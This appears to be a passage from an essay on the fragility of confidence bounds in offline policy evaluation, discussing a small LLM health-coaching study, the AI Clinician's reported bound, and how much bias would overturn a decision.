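Confidence intervals can be very fragile when data are scarce, as a health-coaching pilot shows. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) analysed 23 sessions with seven students, who rated 280 of the coach's answers. They asked whether the coach should always use tools such as web search, never use them or follow certain rules. Always using tools had the highest overall score, 0.304, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.524. Never using them scored 0.044, with an interval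 of −0.045 to 0.198.

The lower bound for always using tools is barely above zero, but the alternative's value is not zero, so the bound does not show that always using tools is better. The two intervals overlap, and an interval for the difference would have been more useful. The bootstrap resampled sessions, but several sessions came from each student, so the data contained less information than 23 independent sessions would. Ozolcer and Bae also had to reconstruct the behaviour probabilities, and their reconstructed probabilities for the choice of tool differed from the observed frequencies by 0.157 on average.

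The overall score also did not show a possible harm to one group of users. Among those with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using tools gave worse results and much lower satisfaction than never using them. The study had only seven students in four groups, so at least one group had a single member, and this finding is a reason to investigate rather than an established effect. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge the small sample but consider the method stable enough to guide further development, a conclusion that seven users are too few to support.

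### Is an imperfect bound better than none?

A defender of bounds can reply that a point estimate depends on the same assumptions and also leaves out the sampling error. The importance-sampling results for language models support this. The point estimates ranked the policies worse than guessing would, and only the wide intervals showed that the estimates were unreliable. Discarding an interval because it omits some errors would also discard that information.

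The AI Clinician illustrates the opposite risk, that a bound gives false assurance. Its developers reported a bound that favoured their policy and used the word "reliably" in the abstract. A reader who saw only the point estimates might have asked for more evidence. False assurance becomes more likely as logs grow, because a larger sample shrinks the interval without reducing the bias from hidden causes or bad models.

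One response is to calculate how much bias would change the decision. In the two-policy example, policy A's lower bound is 0.567 and the baseline is worth 0.55, so an upward bias of 0.017 in the estimate would account for the whole margin. If experts think that unrecorded causes could shift the result by 0.05, the bound does not justify replacing the baseline, whatever its confidence level. It may still justify a small randomised trial, which would measure the difference without that bias.

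Monitoring can reveal that a lower bound is too high but not that an upper bound is too low, because nobody collects the results that would show the second error. An optimistic learner should therefore use an upper bound that stays high where the log has few records, even if this leads to some wasted trials.
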